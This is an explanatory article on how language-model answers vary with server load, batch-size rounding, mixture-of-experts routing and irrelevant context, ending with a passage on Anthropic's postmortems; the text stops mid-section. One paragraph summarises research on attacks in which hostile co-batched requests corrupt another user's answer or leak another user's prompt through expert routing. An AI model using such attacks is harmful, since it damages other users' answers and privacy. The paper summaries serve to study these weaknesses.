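# Unintended dependence of an AI model's behaviour on server load and irrelevant context

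## When is a model's behaviour coupled to something irrelevant?

Most people use large language models through online services whose servers handle many requests at once. Suppose a student sends such a service a multiple-choice physics question at four in the morning, when few others are using it, and sends the same question to the same model at two in the afternoon, when thousands are. The model may give different answers, even though the correct answer is the same. This can happen by chance, because services usually pick the model's words partly at random. But the load, meaning the number and size of the requests the server is handling at that moment, can also alter the calculation behind the answer. When it does, the model's behaviour is coupled to the load.

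A model's behaviour is coupled to something irrelevant when its output or quality depends on a feature that should not matter to the task. Examples include server load, a page of unrelated text before the question, and the order of the answer options.

### From prompt to answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns these logits into probabilities:

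$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or the operator sets. In sampling, the service draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature 0 the formula no longer applies, and the service always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. With either method, each chosen token becomes part of the input to the next step, so one different token early in an answer can change the rest of it.

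*An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes the two phases in which the server does this work. The server first processes the prompt's tokens together, which is called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which is called decode. It stores intermediate results for each token, the key and value vectors, in a key-value cache so that later steps don't have to recompute them.

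Handling one request at a time would leave most of an accelerator chip idle, so servers group requests into batches and run each batch through the model in one pass. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the gain with a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on a single chip. Handling one request at a time produced 24 tokens per second, and using fixed batches of 32 produced 654. The open-source serving program vLLM, which manages its own batches, reached 13,393, but batching is not the only difference between it and the simpler set-ups.

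A fixed batch can't finish until its slowest request does. According to Hugging Face's *Continuous batching architecture*, continuous batching avoids this wait by having the scheduler replace finished requests with waiting ones at every generation step. According to *LLM-Emu* (2026), the serving system Orca introduced the method, and the shape of the batch now changes at every step. A 300-token answer takes about 300 steps, and the other requests in the batch may differ at each one.

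### A definition of coupling

Let $x$ be the task, $y$ the answer and $z$ the irrelevant feature. Write $p(y \mid x, z)$ for the probability of answer $y$ to task $x$ when someone sets the feature to $z$ and holds everything else fixed. The model has no coupling to the feature on task $x$ if

$$p(y \mid x, z) = p(y \mid x, z') \quad \text{for all } y, z \text{ and } z'.$$

Where the equality fails, the size of the coupling is the largest total variation distance between two such distributions:

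$$C(x) = \max_{z,z'} \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y \left| p(y \mid x, z) - p(y \mid x, z') \right|$$

This number runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. It equals the largest change in the probability of any event, such as the answer being correct. A model that solves the physics question 70% of the time on a quiet server and 50% of the time on a busy one therefore has a coupling of at least 0.20 on that question. The coupling may be higher, since the wording or the choice among wrong options may shift too. If the coupling is 0.02, no property of the answer, such as correctness, tone or safety, can change in probability by more than two percentage points.

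The idea has an older form for classifiers, programs that sort an input into categories. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) requires that $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$, where $X(z)$ is the input as it would have been had the irrelevant feature taken the value $z$. The same comparison applies to a language model that samples, except that its output is a distribution instead of one label. In both cases, only $z$ must change. For instance, users may ask harder questions during working hours, which would lower the average score at noon even if the model's behaviour did not depend on the time.

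The definition is awkward to apply to whole texts under greedy decoding. Once the feature is fully specified, each distribution puts all its weight on one text, so the distance is either 0 or 1, and a moved comma counts as much as a wrong diagnosis. We can fix this by letting $y$ be the judged result, right or wrong, instead of the exact words. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) do this in *The Illusion of Robustness*, using repeated samples to estimate the probability of a correct answer to each question with and without 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words in front. This approach misses any coupling that affects only wording or tone.

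### Three standards of sameness

Engineers and researchers who call a model's output "the same" under two conditions may have quite different requirements in mind.

The strictest standard is deterministic inference, as *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines it. For a fixed model and deployment, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state must receive bitwise-identical logits at every output position that both reach, whatever else the server is doing. Ordinary serving does not meet this standard. When Qin, Du and colleagues varied only the batch, vLLM in its default mode gave identical logits for Llama 3.1 8B in 177 of 296 comparisons.

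A weaker standard is that the output distributions are equal, which is the absence of coupling as defined above. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) applies this standard to commercial services. An auditor samples from a reference model with distribution $P$ and from the service with distribution $Q$, and tests whether $P = Q$. The weakest standard in common use is only that average scores on a test set are equal.

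If the logits are bit-identical and the sampler settings are the same, the model's distribution over answers is also the same, because identical logits give identical next-token probabilities and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Average scores are then equal too, because the expected score on each question depends only on how probable each answer is.

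Neither implication holds in reverse. Adding 3 to every logit changes the bits but not the probabilities, because the factor $e^{3/T}$ cancels in the softmax. If the two leading logits move from 9.10 and 9.05 to 9.11 and 9.04, the probabilities change but greedy decoding still chooses the same token. Some serving techniques are designed to preserve the output distribution. In speculative decoding, a method that needs less compute drafts several tokens, and the full model then accepts or rejects them. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* argues that, in theory, this leaves the output distribution unchanged up to the precision of the hardware. The same documentation does not promise stable token probabilities from run to run, and it lists changes in batch size among the reasons.

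Inferring that distributions match because their averages match is a more serious error. A model might solve one question 90% of the time and another 50% of the time on a quiet server, with the two figures swapped on a busy server. The average is 70% in both conditions, but the coupling on each question is at least 0.40. Verma found a milder version of this in prefix caching, where the server reuses stored keys and values if a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. Switching the cache on changed the generated text for 34% to 47% of mathematics problems across three models under greedy decoding, but average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. For Qwen3-8B, about 1.5% of the problems went from right to wrong and about 1.4% went from wrong to right.

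Such flips can cancel almost completely. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) compares a decision model with copies that store its numbers at lower precision. In one 4-bit copy, the answers to 436 questions got worse, but the net change was only six questions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) offers a reason for the near-balance: models tend to choose wrong answers by a smaller margin than right ones, so a larger share of the wrong ones change. Similarly, *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes, 2023) shows theoretically, for predictors in general, that statistical independence from an irrelevant feature does not bound how far a predictor satisfies invariance on individual inputs.

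How strict the standard should be depends on the use. According to Verma, a benchmark paper may need only stable averages, while an engineer who replays a run to find a bug needs identical tokens. A hospital or a bank would presumably want something in between, since its users receive single answers, not averages.

### Coupling and chance

Suppose the model answers the physics question 100 times in the quiet hour and 100 times in the busy one, with sampling switched on. If it gets 70 right in each hour, randomness alone can explain why individual answers differ. If it gets 70 right in one hour and 50 in the other, randomness is a poor explanation. If the success rate were 60% in both hours, the difference would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and a difference of 20 points or more would occur by chance only about once in 200 such comparisons. The result therefore suggests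 coupling, provided nothing else changed between the two hours.

The equal scores don't establish that the model's behaviour is unchanged. A true gap of five points could easily go undetected in samples of this size, and the model might be making different errors while still getting 70 answers right.

Greedy decoding removes deliberate randomness, but a model's answers can still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. They trace the variation to changing batch sizes, which alter the rounding of the arithmetic. By their account, the server is deterministic in that the same complete set of requests always produces the same outputs. But users don't control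 what others send, so a coupling to load looks random to them unless somebody has recorded the load.

The distinction matters when averaging repeated runs. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, point out that averaging removes sampling noise only if every answer comes from the same distribution. If the distribution changes with the time of day, a hundred runs on one afternoon give a precise estimate of performance that afternoon, but the estimate may not hold at other times. To check for such changes, they gave a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. The 6,930 answers had a mean score of 0.63 out of 1. They report daily and weekly rhythms that account for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages.

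That finding is weaker than it sounds. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of about 0.0068 even with no rhythm. The total variance implied by the paper's figures is about 0.0069, so sampling could account for nearly all of it. Tschisgale and Wulff also used a significance threshold that one frequency in twenty would pass by chance. They tested close to 90 frequencies, which would produce about four false peaks, and they found six. The apparent effect that sampling alone produces is called the noise floor, and this result is close to it. They say that they have not shown load to be the cause, and that one task on one model cannot settle how general the pattern is.

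### Which features are irrelevant

The definition does not determine whether $z$ is irrelevant, so a person has to decide by asking whether the correct behaviour would change if only $z$ changed. Reordering the answer options in the physics question would not change it, as long as the labels move with the options and none of them reads "all of the above". Reordering the steps of a recipe usually would, so a model that ignored order and gave the same verdict on "preheat the oven, then bake" and "bake, then preheat the oven" would be making a mistake.

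Even the order of recipe steps is too broad a category to call relevant or irrelevant as a whole. *CaT-BENCH* (2024), a test of how well models understand plans, treats one step as having to follow another only if it needs the other's outcome. Baking bread has to follow heating the oven. In a salad, the cook can combine the leaves before or after mixing the oil and vinegar, so a model's advice should not depend on which step is written first. Veitch and colleagues reach the same conclusion about film reviews, where whether a program should use the film's genre to predict the reviewer's opinion depends on the analyst's judgement and the application.

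Software testers make this judgement in practice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) separates invariance tests, in which the tester alters the input and expects the prediction to stay the same, from directional expectation tests, in which the prediction should change in a specified way. Swapping one place name for another in a customer's complaint is an invariance test. Neither kind needs an answer key, because both compare the program's outputs with each other. But the tester must first judge correctly how the change should affect the prediction.

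### Load and context

Irrelevant features are either load features, which are outside the request, or context features, which are inside it. Qin and colleagues describe how a server under changing load and memory pressure may vary which requests it batches together, split a prompt into chunks of different sizes, or discard and recompute parts of its cache. An operator may also route requests to different machines. Context features include unrelated text, the order of equivalent items, and formatting.

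Users can observe very little of the load. Answers may arrive more slowly, because each step takes at least as long when the batch holds more requests or more prompt tokens. The scheduler in *Deadline-Aware Adaptive Prefill Chunking for Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) relies on this assumption. Slowness is only a rough sign of load, and the time of day is a rougher one. Normally, only the operator can see and log the batch sizes, cache state and routing.

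Context is mostly visible to the user, who can delete the unrelated page, send the question again and compare the answers. This check can fail when an application assembles the prompt with hidden instructions, search results or logs of earlier steps, because the user may never see the text that made the difference. Context and server load are also not fully separate in practice. A long preamble gives the server more to process, and the server may split it into chunks and batch it with different requests, so a test of irrelevant text on a public service also changes some of the load conditions.

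## How can other users' requests change an answer?

Suppose the server puts the student's physics question in a batch with 30 other requests. Those requests can affect the answer even though none of their text appears in the student's prompt. In ordinary serving, the number of requests in the batch changes how the chip rounds its sums. In some models, the content of the other requests can also change which parts of the model process the student's question.

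### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Imagine a chip that keeps three decimal digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, both 4s vanish in the rounding:

$$(1230 + 4) + 4 \;\to\; 1230 + 4 \;\to\; 1230$$

If it adds the two small numbers first, they survive:

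$$1230 + (4 + 4) \;\to\; 1230 + 8 \;\to\; 1240$$

The exact sum is 1238. On this chip the same three numbers have two different sums, depending on how it groups them.

Real chips work with binary digits, but the effect is the same. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. If the chip adds 0.0016 to 1 and then adds 0.0027, the total rounds back to 1 both times. If it first adds 0.0016 and 0.0027, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

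Longer sums can produce more totals, depending on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times, added them up after each shuffle, and got 102 different totals.

### How the batch changes the order

A model computes its logits through a long series of matrix multiplications. Each number in the result of a multiplication is a sum, often of thousands of products. A kernel, a low-level program that carries out one operation on the chip, divides these sums among the chip's cores.

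A large batch has enough sums for every core to work on complete ones. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the kernel may split each sum into parts, have different cores add the parts, and then combine the partial totals. This saves time but changes how the numbers are grouped. In the three-digit example, one core adding from left to right gets 1230, but two cores get 1240 if one holds the 1230 and the other adds the two 4s.

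Load can therefore change an answer without any fault in the software. The number of waiting requests sets the batch size, which determines how the kernel divides each sum and therefore the order of rounding. Batch size can also affect which instruction the kernel uses. Thinking Machines Lab explains that the chip's fast matrix instructions process a whole block of numbers at once, and that a kernel may switch to a smaller instruction when the batch would fill only part of the block. The smaller instruction may add its numbers in a different internal order.

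In exact mathematics, each request's row in a matrix multiplication is independent of the other rows. Thinking Machines Lab tested this on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most of these models, by multiplying one row alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. Some results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose individual terms reached about a million. The kernel, the GPU program that did the multiplication, was therefore not batch-invariant, meaning that a request's results could change with the size of its batch.

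*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lists which common operations have the property. The standard matrix multiplication library, cuBLAS, lacks it, as do the default normalisation kernels in vLLM and in SGLang, another open-source serving program. The attention kernel FlashAttention-3 has it only when splitting is switched off. For most of these kernels, a request's position in the batch makes no difference as long as the total size stays the same. The values in other requests don't enter its sums either, so at a given step a neighbouring request about cooking should have the same effect on rounding as one of equal length about tax law.

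Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, is a harder case because its sums run over the text so far. The order of addition depends on how the server divides up the request. Thinking Machines Lab describes a kernel that processes 128 tokens in blocks of 32, which takes four blocks if it handles them all together. If 80 are already in the key-value cache and the kernel processes the other 48 separately, the 80 take three blocks and the 48 take two, so the sum has five parts instead of four. A server that splits prompts into different chunks when it is busy can therefore change the rounding.

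Serving programs also choose between kernels according to the batch. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that two kernels may each be batch-invariant and still round the same sum differently, so switching between them as the batch grows makes the output depend on the batch again. The source code does not show which kernels agree. In their tests, two settings of an attention kernel gave different values for 31 of 32 token log-probabilities, but 18 tuned configurations of another kernel all matched a fixed reference configuration bit for bit.

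### From a rounding difference to a different text

Rounding usually changes logits very little. With greedy decoding, it can change the chosen token only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. If no logit changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the top two logits must differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ for the choice to change.

Suppose token A has a logit of 20.02 and token B has 20.00. Running the same prompt in a different batch lowers A's logit by 0.015 and raises B's by 0.015, which puts B ahead by 0.01. Under greedy decoding, the model now selects B, so the probability of selecting A falls from 100% to 0%. With sampling at temperature 1, and ignoring all other tokens, it would fall only from 50.5% to 49.75%.

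Yuan and colleagues report a near-tie between two words. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. In the first run, the two words' logits therefore differed by about 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, one rounding step would be enough to explain the change.

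Long answers are more likely to change than short ones, because every token is another chance for a near-tie and one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. If each token had an independent chance $q$ of changing, an answer of $n$ tokens would stay identical with probability $(1-q)^n$. With $q = 0.001$, this probability is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and less than 0.01% for 10,000.

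Gond and colleagues observed this pattern with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again at six requests per second, with 512 tokens per answer. Many pairs of answers matched for the first few hundred tokens, and some matched throughout. But after the first different token, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

### One prompt, a thousand times

In its Feynman experiment, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 greedy completions of 1,000 tokens each with the open model Qwen3-235B and got 80 distinct texts. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", while the other 8 gave "New York City". Both are correct, so this first divergence did no harm. Those 8 completions account for at most 8 of the 80 texts, so at least 72 texts agreed on Queens and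 diverged later.

Thinking Machines Lab then ran the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were identical.

An older explanation is that answers vary because of the timing of the chip's threads, the many small streams of work that run at once. If each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on the order in which the threads finish. Yuan and colleagues give a version of this explanation. Floating-point sums do depend on their order, and some kernels do add numbers in order of arrival. Thinking Machines Lab identifies one in common use, but it is in the backward pass of attention, a calculation needed for training but not for answering a prompt.

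Thread timing does not explain variation in the forward pass, the calculation that produces the logits. According to both Thinking Machines Lab and Gond and colleagues, the kernels in a typical forward pass do not add numbers in the order they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time, even though all the threads ran at once. This test distinguishes between the two explanations better than the 1,000 identical completions do, because the kernels used for those completions add numbers in a fixed order, which would also have removed any variation caused by thread timing.

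Batch size does not explain every difference. Thinking Machines Lab notes that results may differ between GPUs or software versions, even when each gives the same result every time. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), this remains true with batch-invariant kernels. If an operator sends some requests to another type of GPU at busy times, load can still change the answers.

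### How far accuracy and length move

To measure the effect on test scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They did this in BF16, FP32 and FP16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits. The table gives their results on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The accuracy columns show the standard deviation across the 12 settings in percentage points. For length, they calculated the standard deviation in tokens for each problem, then averaged over the problems.

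| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Their greater variation fits the calculation above, since more tokens bring more near-ties. According to Yuan and colleagues, *LLM Stability* (Atil and colleagues, 2024) had already found that longer outputs are less consistent from run to run.

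The 9.15 points on AIME amount to fewer than three problems, since each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. If every setting acted like a fresh random attempt at the test, the standard deviation could reach about 9.1 points with 30 problems and 2.2 points with 500. In BF16, changing the setting therefore seems to change a score under greedy decoding about as much as rerunning the test with sampling.

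Yuan and colleagues show that a different batch size can change an answer, but their results give no reason to think that busy servers produce more wrong answers. They saw no clear trend when they looked at how accuracy varied with each factor separately.

The effect of batch size alone is clearer in the token probabilities. Yuan and colleagues kept the GPUs fixed, varied only the batch size, and measured the probability of the leading token up to the point where the texts diverged. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on two A100 GPUs, the standard deviation of that probability on MATH500 was 0.35 percentage points in BF16 and 0.05 in FP16. FP16's three extra significant binary digits make its rounding steps eight times finer, and the variation was about six and a half times smaller.

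The variation was often larger with four GPUs than with two, perhaps because the GPUs must also add up partial results between them. But in this same test on A100s, four GPUs gave slightly less variation than two.

Small shifts in probability were enough to change most texts. On MATH500, 99.6% of this model's answers differed somewhere across the 12 settings in BF16, and 86% did in FP16. The share was far smaller in FP32, though the paper reports it as 2.2% in the main text and 5.8% in the appendix. Near-ties can therefore still change an answer in FP32, but they do so less often.

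Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling and conclude that limited precision makes sampled scores less reproducible, but their test does not establish that the probability of a correct answer changed. With 16 sampled attempts at each AIME problem, the average scores in BF16 had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.7 points across six combinations of batch size and GPU count. Sampling noise alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points with 16 attempts at 30 problems.

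The share of final answers that change may be more informative for users than the share of texts that change. When Xin and colleagues ran SGLang in its standard mode and changed only the load, the final answer changed on 33 of the 1,319 problems (2.5%) in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

### Experts with limited room

The content of other requests can affect an answer in mixture-of-experts models. Some layers of these models consist of many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the $k$ highest-scoring ones. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, has 128 experts in each such layer and uses 8 for each token.

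Under this rule alone, a token's experts depend only on its own scores. Rounding can still have an effect, because the eighth and ninth experts may be nearly tied. But some systems also limit how many tokens an expert accepts in one pass, so that a few popular experts do not hold up the rest. For $T$ tokens and $E$ experts, a common form of the limit is

$$C = \left\lceil \frac{k\,T\,f}{E} \right\rceil$$

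where the brackets mean rounding up. The capacity factor $f$ sets how much spare room each expert has. At $f = 1$, an expert has room for an equal share of the tokens and no more.

With 8 tokens, 4 experts, $k = 1$ and $f = 1$, each expert has room for $8/4 = 2$ tokens. Suppose the first three tokens in the batch all have expert A as their top choice, and the third belongs to the student. Expert A processes the first two and has no room for the student's. The system drops it, which means the layer skips the expert's computation and passes the token on unchanged. If the second token had come from a request on another subject and gone to expert B, expert A would have processed the student's token.

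Raising each expert's capacity $C$ to $T$ removes the dependence, because an expert can receive at most the $T$ tokens in the batch. In the example, this requires $f = 4$. Greater numerical precision does not help, because the missing computation is not a rounding error.

Overflow is common in small batches even when the router is unbiased. If it assigned the 8 tokens to the 4 experts independently and uniformly at random, the system would drop 1.9 of them on average, or 23%. With 800 tokens it would drop about 2.4%, because random imbalances shrink relative to the capacity. Under these assumptions, a busier server would give better answers.

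An attacker could exploit the capacity limit. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, found that hostile requests in the same batch can make a model answer another user's prompt incorrectly. They describe their set-up as a toy. The model they used, Mixtral-8x7B, has no capacity limit by default, so they added one, and the attack failed without it. Dependence on other requests can also threaten privacy. According to *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), an attacker can recover another user's prompt in models where experts select tokens instead of tokens selecting experts.

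### Do current language models still drop tokens?

The published routing rules of several major open models have no capacity limit. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 as using the same basic rule, which sends each token to its $k$ highest-scoring experts. Developers can reduce overload in other ways. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, uses 6 of 384 routed experts for each token, and its developers adjusted the router during training to keep the load balanced.

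By contrast, *Capacity Overflow* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models for images typically have a hard limit on how many tokens each expert processes, and that tokens beyond the limit are not processed by that expert.

Token dropping therefore seems to be uncommon in recent open language models. But an operator could add a limit that is not in the model's published routing rule, as Hayes and colleagues did. Users of a closed model usually cannot check whether it drops tokens.

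### Borrowing experts to save time

Some researchers have deliberately made routing depend on the rest of the batch, because this can speed up decoding. At each decoding step every request contributes one token, and at moderate batch sizes the chip spends most of an expert layer's time fetching the experts' weights from memory. The time therefore grows with the number of different experts that the batch needs. If 16 tokens each used 8 of 128 experts at random, the expected number would be

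$$128\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{8}{128}\right)^{16}\right) \approx 82$$

Oncescu and colleagues reduce this number by having tokens share experts. The chip loads only the top few experts for each token, say three. Each token's other five places then go to the highest-ranked experts among those already loaded for other tokens. The student's token always gets its top three experts, but the other five depend on other users' requests.

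With three guaranteed experts, this routing method cut the time spent in the expert layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 39%. The model's accuracy on AIME'24 in batches of up to 16 was 80.0%, compared with 80.4% under normal routing.

A request alone in its batch has no other tokens to borrow experts from, so it runs with only its three guaranteed experts. Oncescu and colleagues measured this condition by switching off borrowing, and accuracy fell to 51.2%. The same question could therefore be much more likely to get a correct answer when the server is busy than when it is quiet. With five guaranteed experts the difference nearly disappears, with accuracy at 80.6% without borrowing and 81.5% with it. They suggest guaranteeing more experts when the batch is small, but leave how many as an open problem.

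The paper claims no statistically significant loss of accuracy overall, but its results for the larger Qwen3-235B include an exception. With five guaranteed experts, a setting that made the model's expert layers 15% faster, the score on the programming test LiveCodeBench fell from 68.5% to 66.1%.

Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri (2026), in *BASE*, found a similar dependence on load when they varied the decoding batch from 8 to 128 requests. They tested Oncescu and colleagues' method with only one guaranteed expert, and a related method, SERE, which replaces a missing expert with the most similar one already loaded. Both methods reduced accuracy more when the batch was smaller.

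A missing expert may have no similar expert to replace it. Abbasi and colleagues compared the outputs of different experts for the same token and found almost no similarity, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.04, where 1 means the same direction. In one test of Qwen3-30B-A3B, average accuracy was 74.2% when the missing experts were left out, 27.5% when they were replaced with supposedly similar experts, and 76.5% when they were replaced with the experts ranked next for each token.

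Abbasi and colleagues' own method limits how many experts the chip can load for the whole batch. It estimates how much each token's output would change without each expert, adds up these estimates over the batch, and loads the experts with the largest totals. With a limit of 16 experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B generated tokens 60% faster than the unmodified model and averaged 82.47% over eight tests, compared with 82.50%. Average accuracy was also fairly stable across batch sizes, although Abbasi and colleagues chose a new limit for each size to match the speed of the competing methods.

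With this method, other users' questions can still determine which experts the student's question gets. If 15 requests in the batch are about cooking and only the student's is about physics, an expert that matters only to the physics question may have too small a total to be selected, and the student's tokens must then use other experts. Oncescu and colleagues make the same objection to Lynx, an earlier method that removes the experts chosen least often in the batch. Neither paper reports use in a commercial service, and both report accuracy only as an average over whole test sets.

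## How have serving changes degraded deployed models?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has twice investigated complaints that Claude's answers had become worse and published its findings. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and early September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers the following spring. Both times, engineers found three separate causes, which affected different users over different periods.

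### Short requests on long-context servers

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to let Claude Sonnet 4 read up to a million tokens at once and had configured separate servers for this. On 5 August a routing fault began sending some ordinary short requests to those servers, where they got worse answers. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent more short requests to the million-token servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

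Routing was also "sticky", so once a wrong server had answered a user, the user's next messages were likely to go to the same server. Suppose 100 users send 50 messages each, and 0.8% of the 5,000 messages, or 40, go to the wrong servers. If the system routed every message independently, about a third of the users would get at least one worse answer. If each user stayed on one server throughout, the same error rate would affect only about one user, but that user could get worse answers for the whole conversation.

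About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted, and some were affected much more severely. Misrouting also varied by cloud service, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

Anthropic does not explain why the long-context servers answered short requests worse. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, guesses that the servers ran a differently trained version of the model. If so, some users were getting a different model under the same name, and more precise arithmetic would not have improved their answers.

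### Losing the most probable token

Another of the 2025 faults was in the last step of generation, where the server picks a token. Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which considers only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. To find them on TPUs, Google's accelerator chips, Anthropic used an approximate top-k operation, which quickly selects the $k$ most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least probable of them. Those mistakes should rarely matter, but a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the operation drop the most probable token.

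Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98, "the" 0.012 and "located" 0.008. If the operation drops "Paris", the server picks "the" with probability 60% and "located" with probability 40%. This bug could therefore remove a token that had almost all of the probability, whereas an ordinary rounding difference changes a greedy choice only when two tokens are nearly tied.

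The wrong results appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. They also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

An earlier workaround had hidden the top-k bug. Anthropic added it in December 2024 after noticing that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Engineers later traced the dropped tokens to a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler ran some operations in FP32, so operations that should have identified the same token as most probable sometimes didn't. On 26 August 2025 Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which now seemed unnecessary. The top-k bug then began to affect answers.

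Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, though engineers could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4. They withdrew the new code from all three models and switched to an exact top-k operation, which is slightly less efficient.

The remaining fault was a misconfiguration of the TPU servers on 25 August. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Anthropic's account does not connect it with load. The dates for Opus 4.1 match an early notice from the company, which reported 56.5 hours of lower quality after an update to the serving software. Willison quotes the notice in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* and calls it remarkable, because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

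### Intention and effect

In the same postmortem, Anthropic writes, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Yet a load-balancing change caused the worst of the routing fault. Both can be true if the statement describes only the company's deliberate choices, since its software could still give answers that depend on how it distributes the load.

The statement would be harder to defend if read to mean that load never affects quality, because the top-k bug depended on batch size, which varies with load. Anthropic does not specify which batch sizes triggered the bug, so outsiders can't tell whether busy or quiet hours were worse. The share of misrouted requests also varied by hour, but the postmortem does not compare it with traffic.

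Coupling to load can be deliberate or accidental, and it is different from low quality. A company that makes every answer slightly worse at all hours to save money lowers quality without coupling the answers to load. If it does so only when more than 1,000 requests are waiting, the answers are coupled to load, even though the company planned it.

### Three changes in spring 2026

The first change in Anthropic's 2026 postmortem deliberately traded some quality for speed. An effort setting controls how much reasoning Claude writes out before it answers. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort performed slightly worse but was much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many complained that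 Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and called the change the wrong trade-off.

Many users suspected that Anthropic had lowered the effort because it was short of computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours" (*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, 2026). But a spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to serve demand better (Fortune, 2026). Even if a shortage influenced the decision, medium effort was the default at all hours, so the change did not make answers depend on the load at the time.

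The second change made Claude's behaviour depend on something irrelevant, the length of a user's break. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new message, so that the reasons for its previous edits remain available. The server caches the processed conversation but discards it after a period of inactivity, so resuming an old session is slow and expensive. To reduce the cost, Anthropic decided on 26 March to remove old reasoning, once only, from any session that had been idle for over an hour.

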